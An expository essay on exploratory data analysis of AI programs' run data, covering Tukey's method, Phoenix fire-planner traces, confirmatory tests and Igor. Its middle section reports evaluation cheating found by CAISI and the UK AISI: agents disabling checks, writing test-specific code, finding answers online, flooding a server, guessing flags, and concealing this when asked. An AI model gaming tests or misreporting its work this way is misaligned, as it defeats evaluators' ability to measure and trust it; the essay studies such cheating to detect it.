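# Exploratory Data Analysis of AI Programs' Behaviour

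## Run data, exploration and hypothesis testing

Exploratory data analysis means searching data for patterns without fixing a hypothesis in advance. The statistician John Tukey and his associates developed it as a distinct tradition from the early 1960s onward, and it later spread to other fields, including psychology and factory quality control. Researchers in artificial intelligence apply it to their own programs. They run a program many times, record its behaviour, and look for patterns that might explain why it succeeds or fails.

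A *run* is one execution of an AI program on one task under known settings. *Run data* is everything researchers record from runs: measurements, sequences of events, text, scores, and the settings.

### What a run leaves behind

The simplest run data are measurements. Cohen, St. Amant and Hart (1992), in *Early Warnings of Plan Failure, False Positives and Envelopes*, collected a large set of them from Phoenix, a program that plans how to fight simulated forest fires. They repeatedly picked two points 70 km apart on the program's map, had the planner work out a route, and simulated a vehicle driving it. Every 1,000 simulated seconds they estimated how far the vehicle still had to go. With a deadline of 15,000 seconds, 654 of the 1,139 trips succeeded and 485 failed. Here are three trips in roughly that format, with invented figures:

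| Trip | Km left after 5,000 s | Km left after 10,000 s | Arrived by 15,000 s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 8 | yes |
| B | 66 | 40 | no |
| C | 62 | 20 | yes |

A program can also leave a *trace*, the time-ordered record of events in one run. To make traces comparable, researchers usually replace each event with a short code for its type. The Phoenix traces that Howe (1996) analyses in *Dependency Detection* alternate between failures and the planner's recovery actions. An invented example might read F1 R2 F3 R1 F1 R2 F3, where F1 stands for a bulldozer falling behind schedule, R2 for a change of route, F3 for an empty fuel tank and R1 for a call to the fuel truck. The change of route comes just before the empty tank twice in these seven events, which may be chance. If F3 followed R2 disproportionately often across many traces, compared with how often it followed other events, *Detecting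 and Explaining Dependencies in Execution Traces* (Howe and Cohen, 1996) would call the relation a *dependency* and R2 its *precursor*.

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop to act in. Today's agents leave a *transcript*, a trace made mostly of text: prompts, model replies, tool calls and their results. Suppose the task is to repair a small program that crashes on an empty date. The transcript opens with a prompt that describes the crash and lists the available tools. In its first reply, the model proposes to find the function that reads dates and calls a search tool. The scaffold runs the search and appends a notice that it timed out after 30 seconds. The model then calls the editing tool on a file it has never opened, and the tests fail. After two more edits, the model states in its last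 reply that the crash is fixed, although the tests still fail.

An analyst can turn a transcript into coded events (search, timeout, edit, failed test) and the events into counts (one timeout, three edits), but cannot reverse either step. For example, a count of three edits doesn't show whether the agent read the file before editing it. What an analyst can find therefore depends a good deal on which form of the data the researchers kept.

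### Exploratory analysis

Tukey set out his approach in a 1977 textbook, *Exploratory Data Analysis*. *Principles and Procedures of Exploratory Data Analysis* (Behrens, 1997), a survey for psychologists, describes the aim of the approach as answering the broad question "what is going on here?" and repeats Tukey's comparison of the analyst to a detective. Tukey saw exploration more as an attitude toward data than as a set of techniques. The same calculation can be exploratory for one person and not for another, depending on what they want from it and how closely they look at the data while doing it.

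The core of the method fits on one line, which appears in Tukey's 1993 lectures, *Exploratory Data Analysis: Past, Present, and Future*:

data = fit + residual

The fit is the analyst's current description of the data, and the residual is what that description does not capture. Tukey stressed that every fit is incomplete as well as uncertain. The analyst looks for structure in the residual, describes it, and then repeats the process on what remains.

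The three invented trips illustrate this. A vehicle that covers 70 km at a steady pace in exactly 15,000 seconds has 46.7 km left after 5,000 seconds and 23.3 km left after 10,000. If we use this steady pace as the fit and subtract it from the table, trip A has residuals of −16.7 and −15.3 km, so it stays ahead of the pace by about the same margin. Trip B has residuals of +19.3 and +16.7 km, so it stays behind. Trip C goes from +15.3 to −3.3 km. Something slowed that vehicle early and then stopped slowing it, which a steady pace can't account for. The next step would be to look at the terrain near the start of trip C, and then at whether other trips with the same change in residuals began on similar ground.

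Exploratory analysts rely heavily on graphs, because a graph shows many values at once, while an average merges them. A good picture, in Tukey's words, "forces us to notice what we never expected to see". Behrens gives the example of the psychologist Cyril Burt, who in 1961 reported average IQs for fathers and sons across several social classes. Burt's table shows that the sons' averages rise with the fathers', but a plot also shows that the points lie on a line so straight that they cast doubt on whether the data are genuine.

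Tukey's account leaves the order of work fairly open. De Mast and Trip (2007), drawing on many quality-improvement projects, divided the work into three steps: display the data, identify the salient features, and interpret them. For the Phoenix trips, the display could be a chart with one line per trip, showing the distance left at each reading. A salient feature might be a bundle of lines that stay flat at first and then drop steeply. Interpretation means asking what would produce such a bundle. Perhaps all of those trips begin off-road, and the planner is slow to bring vehicles to a road. Because this step produces a hypothesis, De Mast and Trip include abduction in their framework, which is reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation.

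These steps also involve a good deal of routine work. Liu (1996), in *Intelligent data analysis*, lists checks for errors, outliers and missing values, corrections, summaries and changes of scale as part of the initial examination. Tukey emphasised changes of scale, noting that it may be wiser to analyse the logarithms or square roots of the numbers than the numbers themselves. Run data often need this. If most runs of an agent take two minutes and a few take five hours, a plot of the raw times squeezes nearly all the runs into one corner.

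For Tukey, exploratory data analysis included a willingness to notice some patterns that arose by chance along with patterns that last. Telling them apart requires a different kind of analysis.

### Confirmatory tests

A *confirmatory test* checks a hypothesis that somebody stated before looking at the data used to check it. Suppose an engineer has read some transcripts like the one about the empty date, and suspects that the agent fails more often when its search tool times out. The engineer writes the hypothesis down and then collects twenty new runs, ten with a timeout and ten without. (All of these figures are invented.)

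| | Run failed | Run succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search timed out | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No timeout | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

This *two-by-two contingency table* counts the runs in each of the four combinations of two yes-or-no properties. The failure rate is 80% with a timeout and 20% without, which looks like a large difference, but there are only twenty runs.

The test starts from the *null hypothesis*, the assumption that there is no relation, in this case between timeouts and failures. If it is true, the ten failures were equally likely to fall on any ten of the twenty runs, and there are 184,756 ways to choose ten runs out of twenty. Exactly eight failures fall on the ten runs with a timeout in 45 × 45 = 2,025 of these ways, nine in 10 × 10 = 100, and all ten in one. Eight or more therefore do so in 2,126 of the 184,756 ways, or about 1.2%.

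The 0.012 is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. This calculation is Fisher's exact test. An engineer who had no prior view about the direction would also count tables equally lopsided the other way, which raises the p-value to 0.023. Howe's Phoenix work used a related test, the G-test, on tables that count events in traces instead of whole runs.

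P-values are easy to misread. A p-value of 0.012 is calculated by assuming that timeouts are irrelevant, so it does not mean there is a 1.2% chance that they are. It also does not show that timeouts cause failures, because searches may time out mostly in large codebases, where the agent would do badly anyway.

By convention, many researchers call a result "significant" when its p-value is below 0.05. Tukey complained that this led people in his day to take significant results as established and treat the others as if the effect were zero. In the invented table, for example, moving one failure from the upper row to the lower would make the split seven against three and raise the p-value to 0.089. The result would no longer be significant, but the agent would still fail more than twice as often after a timeout, so it would be odd to conclude that timeouts make no difference.

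The order of events matters as much as the arithmetic. For Tukey, truly confirmatory analysis called for data collected after someone had clearly formulated the question. If the engineer had instead tried dozens of properties on the same twenty runs and picked out timeouts because that table was the most lopsided, the sum would still come to 0.012, but it would no longer measure what it appears to. A search through many properties is likely to turn up some lopsided table even when nothing is going on. (Statisticians who report many patterns at once therefore try to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported patterns that are not real.)

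Behrens compares exploration to seeking an indictment in criminal law, and confirmation to seeking a conviction. Behrens notes that the comparison fails at one point, because a court may hear the same witness whose story first raised the suspicion, whereas a scientist must test a hypothesis on different data from the data that suggested it. With enough runs, an analyst can set part of the data aside for the test before exploring the rest.

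Exploration and confirmation also overlap in practice. Tukey placed a "rough confirmatory" stage between them, in which the analyst uses confidence intervals or significance tests to judge how far to trust an apparent pattern already found. He held that most studies should combine exploration with confirmation, and that exploration comes first because analysts need to find a question before they can test it.

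### Averages, benchmarks and single runs

Much routine work with run data, such as computing averages and percentages, resembles exploration but is not exploration. Behrens warns that simple summaries can hide as much as they reveal. In the real Phoenix trips, for example, the average distance left after 5,000 seconds was about 54 km. Cohen and colleagues separated the trips by their eventual outcome and found two very different groups behind that average. Of the 485 trips that would fail, 261 still had 60 km or more to cover, compared with only 37 of the 654 that would succeed. The distance left was therefore a usable early sign of failure, which the average alone did not show.

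Benchmarking, by contrast, measures how well programs perform on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła et al., 2026) tested language models as data analysts. Each agent had to use the records of a simulated supply chain to work out which products from which suppliers were defective. The team tried fifteen model configurations under four conditions, with five runs in each, and recorded each run's completion time and a score between 0 and 1 for how well the answer matched the truth. The best configuration's average score fell from 0.87 to 0.70 after a discount for inconsistency between runs, and the runners-up lost considerably more. These results are enough for a company that wants to choose a model, but learning what the weaker agents did wrong would require reading the transcripts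 and looking for steps that recur in the low-scoring runs.

Debugging a single run comes closer to exploration and often provides material for it. A programmer who debugs the empty-date transcript wants to know why that run failed, and may well find that the search timed out and the agent edited the wrong file. But one transcript cannot establish a *pattern*, which is a regularity across runs. The timeout might occur once in a thousand runs, or it might occur in half of them and usually do no harm. Finding out requires counting timeouts in the runs that succeeded as well as those that failed. In the invented table, an engineer who looked only at the ten failures would see that eight involved a timeout, but would not know whether timeouts were just as common among the successes.

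### Phoenix

Much of the early work exploring the behaviour of AI programs used Phoenix, which Paul Cohen's group built at the University of Massachusetts. *Trial by Fire* (Cohen, Greenberg and colleagues, 1989) presents Phoenix both as a real-time planner that manages simulated forest fires and as research into how agents' design, behaviour and environment depend on one another.

The setting is a computer map of Yellowstone National Park, with its roads, obstacles, elevations and ground cover. *Identifying Contributors to Failure in Phoenix* (Howe, 1996) lists the agents there: watchtowers, fuel trucks, helicopters, bulldozers, and a "fireboss" that coordinates the others without controlling them. The planner fights a fire by surrounding it with fireline, a barrier that the bulldozers build. A bulldozer therefore has to reach the right place and finish its stretch of line before the fire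 arrives.

Phoenix can treat a plan as a failure before its deadline passes. For every plan, the planner sets a slack time envelope (Cohen and colleagues' term), which limits how much work may remain at each moment. If a plan requires a vehicle to drive 10 km in 10 minutes, the envelope allows a short period of no progress at the start (the slack), after which the permitted remaining distance falls in a straight line to zero at the deadline. The planner checks progress at regular intervals, and if the vehicle has more distance left than the envelope permits, it modifies or replaces the plan. This is sometimes a mistake, because a vehicle that starts slowly and speeds up later, like the one in trip C, may break the envelope and still be on course to arrive in time. A looser envelope would avoid that mistake but would take longer to detect real failures.

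Plans in Phoenix failed for many reasons. Some were environmental, since the spread of a fire depends on the wind, the terrain, the type and moisture of the fuel, and natural boundaries such as rivers and lakes. The agents were also hard to predict because they filled in the details of their plans as they went along and reacted to whatever was near them, including an approaching fire. But Howe (1992) observes in *Analyzing Failure Recovery to Improve Planner Design* that, during development, failures could often be traced to the planner's own actions.

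The designers had written the planner and could read all of its code, but they had no perfect model of the world in which it acted. They therefore could not be certain whether an action would interfere with a later one in the same plan, or help in the short term but do harm later. Recovery actions made this problem especially serious. A change of route might repair the immediate failure but leave a bulldozer short of fuel an hour later, after the wind had changed, other agents had moved and the planner had revised the plan again. In a single trace, the shortage would look like bad luck rather than a result of the route change.

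## Why explore before testing

The designers of Phoenix could have tested almost any hypothesis about fuel shortages, but they would have needed some reason to suspect a route change from an hour earlier. The case for exploring before testing starts from this difficulty. It runs as follows:

1. The behaviour of an AI program depends on the program, its task and its environment together, so reading the program is not enough to predict it.
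2. From a test, researchers learn about the question they asked, and little about questions they did not think of.
3. A total score can be correct even though its obvious interpretation is wrong.
4. Researchers should therefore look for patterns they did not foresee before deciding what to test.

The premises come from several researchers, and some of them would accept the conclusion only with conditions.

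### Program, task and environment

Newell (1972), in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, wrote that to predict what someone will do in an experiment, a psychologist must know the person's goals, the structure of the task, and the fixed structure of the person's mental processes. The psychologist can then work out which methods the person might use, and the method largely determines the behaviour. The code of an AI program corresponds only to the fixed structure, so a programmer who knows every line still has to find out how the program will behave on a particular task in particular surroundings.

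Langley (1988), in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, applied similar reasoning to programs that learn. Their behaviour depends on the learning algorithm, what they already know about the subject, and the environment. Langley considered most learning algorithms too complex for formal analysis and recommended experiments that vary several conditions in combination. He expected the field's most surprising results to be cases where one method beats another in one environment but loses to it in a second. Dietterich (1997), in *Fundamental Experimental Research in Machine Learning*, went further and argued that mathematics could never remove the need for experiments, because a learning algorithm works well only if its assumptions match the structure of the world.

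Where formal analysis is possible, it often covers only extreme cases. *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 1991) examined 150 of the 160 papers from AAAI-90, a major AI conference. The most common kind of analysis concerned the worst case, such as the longest time an algorithm could take. Such analysis does not show how often the worst case occurs. One paper reported that an algorithm's running time could grow exponentially, but that a fully optimised version often gave good results.

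An AI program's behaviour is even harder to predict when its environment is physical. *Stretching the Traditional Notion of Experiment in Computing* (Schiaffonati, 2015) describes a robot that has to travel from one place to another. It is programmed to avoid obstacles with straight sides, but it meets a round one. The robot might choose the wrong manoeuvre, choose the right one but carry it out badly, or hit a software bug. Even its designers can hardly predict which of these will happen.

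In 2019 the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan and colleagues turned this kind of observation into a research programme. Their article *Machine behaviour* proposes that researchers study AI systems in their surroundings, much as biologists study animals, and ask how a behaviour works, how it develops, what function it serves and how it evolved. The programme also covers groups of machines, and groups of machines and people, whose joint behaviour nobody could infer from one program's code.

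Cohen explicitly rejected the view that a program's behaviour is unpredictable in principle. A model of one critical component, such as a bottleneck, may be enough to predict roughly how a whole program will perform. But such predictions can fail. The Phoenix group used a model to predict the most efficient order for solving a set of problems, and in one of four experimental conditions the planner performed very inefficiently. The model described the environment correctly, but one of its assumptions about the planner's design was wrong, and even the people who had built the planner needed an experiment to discover this.

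### Questions that nobody asks

Cohen later wrote a textbook, *Empirical Methods for Artificial Intelligence* (1995), which covers exploratory tools as well as experiments and hypothesis tests. In the chapter *Basic Issues in Experiment Design*, Cohen notes that researchers in an exploratory study may find a difference they were not looking for.

The chapter's main example compares two document retrieval systems, one of which has a better parser for compound nouns. Suppose, with invented figures, that both systems find 70% of the relevant documents for simple queries, but that for queries with compound nouns one finds 70% and the other 50%. A researcher who tests only simple queries will correctly report that the systems perform equally well on them, and adding thousands more simple queries wouldn't reveal the difference. The researcher needs a reason to include compound nouns, and a statistical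 test on simple queries cannot provide one.

In 1990 most AI researchers were not asking questions of this kind at all, at least in print. Cohen counted how many of the 150 conference papers contained various kinds of evidence:

| Content of the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one example | 133 | 89% |
| Some analysis | 104 | 69% |
| Trials on a task beyond a single example | 63 | 42% |
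| A demonstration of performance | 45 | 30% |
| Hypotheses or predictions | 25 | 17% |
| Follow-up of results, or unexpected or negative results | 24 | 16% |

Only eight papers reported an unexpected result, and only four a negative one. Cohen did not count the bare claim that a program works, or works better than another, as a hypothesis. A single reader classified all the papers and nobody checked how reliable those judgements were, so the exact shares may be inaccurate. But the shortage is too large for a few misclassified papers to explain.

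Cohen concluded that AI researchers ran few real experiments mainly because they had no hypotheses to test. More benchmarks would therefore produce more demonstrations of performance but not more hypotheses.

Machine learning researchers later adopted statistical tests widely, but this did not solve the problem. Drummond (2006), in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)*, describes the usual experiment. Researchers train two algorithms on a set of standard datasets, test whether their scores differ statistically significantly on each, and declare the algorithm with more wins better. The null hypothesis is that the two algorithms perform exactly alike. Drummond reports a common view that some difference nearly always exists, so a researcher with enough data can always find a significant one. A count of wins also does not show where or why an algorithm does better. Drummond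 cites Tukey in support of a larger role for exploration.

### Correct scores and wrong interpretations

A correctly calculated score can still mislead. Langley gives two examples. A classifier that is right 91% of the time is unimpressive if 90% of the cases belong to the same category, because always guessing that category would do almost as well. However, a classifier that is right only 69% of the time may be close to the best possible if 30% of the labels in the data are wrong.

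Averages can also create regularities that are not present in any individual run. Newell warned psychologists never to average over methods, meaning never to pool people who perform a task in different ways. A classic mistake concerns people who learn something all at once. Here are three invented learners, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Attempt | Learner A | Learner B | Learner C | Average |
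|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

None of the three learned gradually, although the steady rise in the average suggests that they did. Similarly, an agent's success rate could rise smoothly as it gets more time even if each task depends on a single step that the agent either finds or does not.

The most direct example comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models. In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported that CAISI had searched the transcripts of its past agent evaluations for cheating. A model cheats, in their sense, when it exploits a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluators have implemented it, making the result invalid as a measurement. According to NIST's *Background* page on the project, a model can cheat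 without breaking an explicit rule or understanding that the solution was unwelcome.

CAISI describes one case from CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack servers through known software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o had to write a specially formatted request that would trap a server in an infinite loop. Instead, it sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The scoring system checked only whether the server was still responding, so it correctly recorded a success, but that success was not evidence that GPT-4o could exploit the vulnerability.

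CAISI found more cases on CVE-Bench and on two other benchmarks, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. In Cybench, agents solve security puzzles from past competitions to find a secret string, or "flag". In SWE-bench Verified, they fix real bugs in open-source software, and automated tests check the fixes.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Successful cases found | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
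| Cybench (40 tasks) | Found flags or solutions online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Read a newer version of the code | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Disabled checks or wrote code that suited only the tests | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version (15 tasks) | Produced the required effect without the intended vulnerability | Several, by at least five models | 4.8% |

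CAISI used language models to search the transcripts, and people then checked each apparent success. The search may have missed some cases, so the shares are lower bounds.

Most of these shares are small, but they are averages too. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI ran five models once on each of the 498 tasks, for a total of 2,490 runs. The agent gamed the tests in five of those runs, or 0.2%, but all five were runs of o4-mini, so they account for one percentage point of that model's score. An error of that size could reverse the order of two closely matched models. On CVE-Bench, the cases were concentrated in a few tasks instead, because several models discovered the same loopholes in them. Evaluators can repair a faulty task, and CVE-Bench's developers have since released a version that closes several loopholes.

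The transcripts also contained a lot of behaviour that did not affect the scores. All fourteen models in one Cybench analysis tried to guess a flag at least once without solving the puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts. None of the guesses succeeded. An agent that guesses wrongly scores zero, as does one that works on the puzzle but fails, so no one could have detected the guessing from the scores alone.

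Newer models still try to cheat. CyberScoop reported in July 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute had given cybersecurity tasks to three newer OpenAI models and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Every model that the institute tested for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning, so evaluators cannot rely on an agent's own account of how it earned its score.

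### Exploration as a first step

If researchers cannot predict a program's behaviour from its code, and cannot rely on tests or scores to reveal what they failed to anticipate, they have to look at the behaviour itself. Schiaffonati calls this kind of study an "explorative experiment", in which researchers investigate what an artefact can do in its environment when they have no adequate theory of it.

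The lack of a theory changes when researchers can control an experiment. In a traditional experiment, they decide beforehand which factors to vary and which to hold constant. In an explorative experiment, they can make some of these decisions only once the artefact is operating in its environment, which Schiaffonati calls control "a posteriori". For example, designers of rescue robots cannot model every disaster site, so they run the robots, see which features of the site cause trouble, and improve the design accordingly.

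Exploration also has a place earlier in research. The editorial *Exploratory Research in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 1990) describes a first phase in which researchers identify a new kind of task and define it precisely, before they develop, evaluate and compare methods. Dietterich warned that a field without this phase can decline into "algorithm polishing", with small gains on familiar problems. The editorial does not discuss searching run data, so it supports the argument here only by analogy.

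An engineer need not explore before every test, because a good question can also come from a theory, an earlier study or a user's complaint. But even carefully chosen tests are a poor guide to whether researchers have missed something. For that reason, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises evaluators to search actively for cheating instead of waiting until a score looks odd.

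### Theory and expectations

Cohen raised what is probably the most serious objection to exploration. The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum had argued that, because intelligence was still so poorly understood, the best way to study it was to build programs, run them and learn from the surprises. Cohen replied that a program can surprise only an experimenter who expected something else, and that expectations require at least an informal model of the program.

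The survey gives this reply some support. Cohen divided the papers into 104 that mainly developed models and algorithms, 37 that mainly built systems, and eight that did both. By a broad measure that included predictions, follow-up studies and surprising results, 22% of the papers on models and algorithms showed evidence that the researchers had expectations, compared with 11% of the systems papers and five of the eight that did both. The last group is tiny, but the contrast fits Cohen's view that people who build systems without models seldom know what to look for.

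Cohen's favourite examples nevertheless contain a lot of exploration. In one, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette studied an agent that ignored options incompatible with what it already intended to do. They expected the benefits and drawbacks of this filter to depend on how fast the environment changed, so they varied that speed, but they had to learn the form of the relationship from the data. The filter's drawbacks outweighed its benefits in every condition, although the ratio of benefits to drawbacks improved as the environment changed faster.

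Cohen listed discovering behaviours among the main purposes of experiments, along with testing predictions and probing models. The objection therefore applies to people who change settings at random and hope for a surprise, but not to Tukey's method, in which the analyst always has a current description of the data and studies what it does not account for.

If analysts need expectations in order to explore, however, they may find only what they expect. CAISI, for example, looked for agents that read later versions of the code in a project's history because users of SWE-bench Verified had already reported this behaviour. It also looked for code that merely satisfied the tests because other evaluators had reported that. Analysts can count cases of a known problem this way, but they are likely to overlook unfamiliar problems.

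Such searches can still show that the analyst's expectations were wrong. In the project histories, CAISI found that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes viewed later changes to the code, but found no case in which a model had viewed the official solution to its own task. CAISI also discovered a leak it had caused itself, when it realised that agents had found a Cybench solution accidentally left in a configuration file. The reports that guided CAISI came from people who had noticed something odd in their own runs. For example, NIST describes how the evaluation group METR observed models altering the code that scored them.

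I don't think this is a complete answer, because no method can guarantee that analysts will notice things they have no concept for.

An analyst can reduce the risk of missing patterns by reading a random sample of transcripts without a preset list of categories, although this takes time. However, a very broad search will also find some patterns that are due to chance.

### Measured effects

People making decisions usually need to know how large an effect is. If a company is choosing between two agents, learning that one sometimes edits files it has not read is of little use unless the company also knows how often this happens, how much harm it does, and how much a change would help.

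Exploration alone rarely provides such numbers, and many significance tests don't either. Drummond recommends replacing them with confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible sizes for an effect. In the invented comparison of search timeouts, the failure rates of 80% and 20%, from ten runs each, differ by 60 percentage points. The usual approximation for the standard error of this difference is

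√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 10) ≈ 0.18

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 25 to 95 percentage points. The approximation is crude with so few runs, but it shows a manager that the effect could be moderate or enormous, which the p-value of 0.012 does not. It may be worth paying for more runs before rebuilding the search tool.

Researchers still need experiments to measure effects, but exploration helps them decide which effects to measure. According to NIST, Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers on the internet. When it blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. The experiment measured the effect of blocking access, but Scale AI would have had little reason to run it without first noticing that the models were looking up answers.

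### Twenty questions

At a 1972 symposium, Newell made a more general complaint about experimental research. He praised the papers other psychologists presented but doubted that they would ever add up to an understanding of the mind. Psychologists discovered one phenomenon after another and studied each by asking questions with two possible answers, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or in parallel. Newell compared this to a game of twenty questions with nature. He listed 59 phenomena and 24 of these two-way questions, and observed that the questions seemed to become less clear over time instead of getting settled.

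Cohen's textbook takes up the complaint in *Ecological Validity* through an imaginary debate between two friends. Fred argues that AI programs are too complicated for simple experiments. If researchers control every factor except one, they will get only small results, each applying to a single system. Abigail replies that people are complicated too, yet psychologists manage to experiment on them. Most of the factors that worry Fred do not need individual control, because random sampling can turn them into noise.

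Cohen agrees with both of them. Complexity does not prevent control, but researchers can achieve control by making the situation so artificial that the results no longer matter elsewhere. The textbook cites Steve Hanks's criticism of experiments in Tileworld, a simple simulated world for testing agents. The agents had at most four basic actions and got complete information about their world without effort. Hanks argued that the experimenters still had to show that their findings would apply without those simplifications.

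Cohen's remedy is to begin with a research question that matters beyond the experiment. *The Purposes of Experiments*, in the same chapter, describes a hypothetical researcher who compares the speed of two learning algorithms only to find out which is faster. Cohen calls this a "face value experiment" and thinks it very unlikely to answer anyone else's question. By contrast, psychologists compare identical twins raised together and apart to separate the effects of genes and upbringing, so their results interest many people who don't study twins.

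Newell's complaint applies to exploration as well as testing, because the pattern of research he criticised included discovering new phenomena. A list of odd behaviours in transcripts could also grow for years without the findings fitting together. Newell's proposed remedies all force results to fit together. Researchers could build complete models that perform the experimental task, study one complex task in full, or build a single program that performs many different tasks. As an example of close fit, Newell cited Donald Dansereau's model of how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads. Dansereau measured the model's parameters in separate small studies instead of adjusting them to match the final results.

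Newell thought psychologists kept disputing their results partly because they did not know the mind's control structure, the arrangement that determines which operation comes next. Researchers who study AI programs have an advantage because they can inspect and change the control structure of a planner like Phoenix. They can therefore ask which part of the program produces a pattern, and whether two patterns have the same source. If they skip these questions, Newell's complaint applies to exploration as much as to testing.

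### When to test without exploring

Sometimes a confirmatory study with no exploration is the better choice. The clearest case is a decision where the question is already fixed and the measure of success is trustworthy. Schiaffonati borrows an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a clinical trial of a painkiller. The trial measures pain relief, which is the outcome of interest, and tests a treatment that doctors might give, so it can guide their decision directly. An engineer deciding whether a new search tool reduces an agent's failures is in much the same position, provided that the agent cannot pass the tasks by cheating.

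Replication is another such case, because the question comes from an earlier study. Schiaffonati describes an experiment on whether design patterns, which are reusable solutions to common programming problems, help people who work on software. The original study used 29 volunteers from one organisation, who worked with pen and paper. The researchers who repeated it hired 44 professionals from several companies and gave them a real programming environment. They stated their expectations beforehand, and repeating the study would have lost much of its value if they had looked for new questions instead.

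A well-developed theory can also make exploration unnecessary. Cohen describes how Oren Etzioni attributed the success of PRODIGY/EBL, a program that learned from its own problem solving, to a particular structure in the problems it faced. If this explanation was right, the program should do worse on problems without that structure. Etzioni constructed such problems and found that the program did do worse on them.

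Finally, exploration uses up data. Suppose the engineer with the timeout hypothesis can do only twenty runs. If all twenty go to the test, failure rates of 80% with a timeout and 20% without give a p-value of 0.012. If the engineer uses ten runs for exploration and ten for the test, the same rates mean four failures in five runs with a timeout and one in five without. There are 252 ways to distribute five failures over ten runs, and 26 of them put at least four among the runs with a timeout, so the p-value rises to about 0.10. An engineer who already has a clear question and very few runs should use them all for the test.

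## Exploring measurements across many runs

An engineer with twenty runs has little data to spare for exploration. Cohen's group had more, because it could simulate hundreds of fires and take about forty measurements of each. But a table with 385 rows and forty columns holds 15,400 numbers, which is too many to find patterns in just by reading.

*Tools for Empirically Analyzing AI Programs* (Anderson, Hart and colleagues, 1995) describes two tools for producing and studying such tables. CLIP (Common Lisp Instrumentation Package) runs experiments on large programs written in Lisp, such as planners and their simulators. The researcher specifies which settings to vary and which data to collect, and CLIP writes the results to files. CLASP (Common Lisp Analytical Statistics Package) provides graphs, statistical tests and ways of rearranging the data. Researchers can use it through a graphical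 interface or process the data directly with Lisp functions.

### Basic operations

An analyst usually starts by looking at one measurement at a time. A histogram shows how many runs fall into each range of values. Suppose an agent takes 12 minutes on average, but the histogram has one hump at 4 minutes and another at 20. Hardly any run takes 12 minutes, and the agent may be doing the task in two different ways. A tall spike at exactly 30 minutes would more likely come from a time limit in the scaffold, in which case nobody knows how long those runs would have taken without the limit.

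When the values fall into groups, the analyst can look at each group separately. Igor, an exploratory analysis program that Cohen built with Robert St. Amant, finds breaks by sorting the values and looking for unusually large steps between neighbours. Run times of 3, 4, 4, 5, 19, 20 and 22 minutes have steps of 1, 0, 1, 14, 1 and 2, so the break lies between 5 and 19. The analyst then looks for another variable that separates the two groups, such as the type of task or the first tool the agent called.

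Changing the scale of a measurement can turn a curve into a straight line, and the scale that does this can suggest what mechanism produced the curve. If a planner takes 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds to solve problems with one to five goals, the base-2 logarithms of those times are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which rise in a straight line with the number of goals. Each extra goal doubles the time, as it would if the planner had two options per goal and tried every combination.

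In *Automated Analysis of Complex Data* (1994), St. Amant and Cohen point out that removing outliers before a transformation can give a very different result from removing them afterwards. If the same planner takes 64 seconds on a problem with six goals, that time looks extreme next to the others. An analyst who discards it before transforming the times loses a point that fits the doubling exactly.

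A fitted line summarises how one measurement changes with another, and the residuals show where the summary fails. One very large residual identifies a run worth reading in full. If the residuals spread out as the values grow, a change of scale may help. If they are negative at both ends and positive in the middle, the relationship isn't straight, and the analyst can fit either a curve or separate lines to different parts of the range.

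St. Amant and Cohen illustrate this choice with an example adapted from Tukey, the population of the United States from 1800 to 1950. Growth speeds up, so the analyst first takes square roots, but the residuals still have a pattern. On the original scale, the points from about 1900 onward lie close to a straight line, so the analyst splits the data there and takes logarithms of the earlier part. The resulting description is exponential growth up to 1900 and linear growth after it. The residuals of the linear part also show a dip around 1940.

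### Thinking speed in Phoenix

The same choice came up when St. Amant and Cohen used Igor on a Phoenix experiment, but the answer was much less clear. The experiment examined how fast the fireboss, the agent that plans and coordinates the firefighting, could compute relative to how fast the fire changed. A parameter called the Real-Time Knob sets how much computing time the fireboss gets per unit of simulated time. At 1.0, the value the designers used while developing Phoenix, five minutes pass in the simulated forest for every second of computation. At lower settings, the fire spreads further while the fireboss works out a plan.

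The group ran 385 trials of one scenario, in which the fireboss had four bulldozers. They used six settings of the knob, from 0.333 to 1.666, and wind speeds of 3, 6 and 9 km/h, since fire spreads faster and less predictably in stronger wind. The measurements included whether the fireboss succeeded and how much area burned.

Success is either 1 or 0, so plotting it against the knob setting gives only two rows of points. Igor therefore grouped the trials by setting and averaged each group to get its success rate. It then fitted a straight line to the six rates. The residuals increased up to a point and then decreased.

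The success rates in this table are invented, but they produce residuals of the same shape. The second column shows simulated minutes per second of computation, which is five divided by the setting.

| Knob setting | Minutes per second | Success rate | Straight line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 15 | 35% | 44% | −9 |
| 0.454 | 11 | 44% | 48% | −4 |
| 0.555 | 9 | 53% | 51% | +2 |
| 0.714 | 7 | 65% | 56% | +9 |
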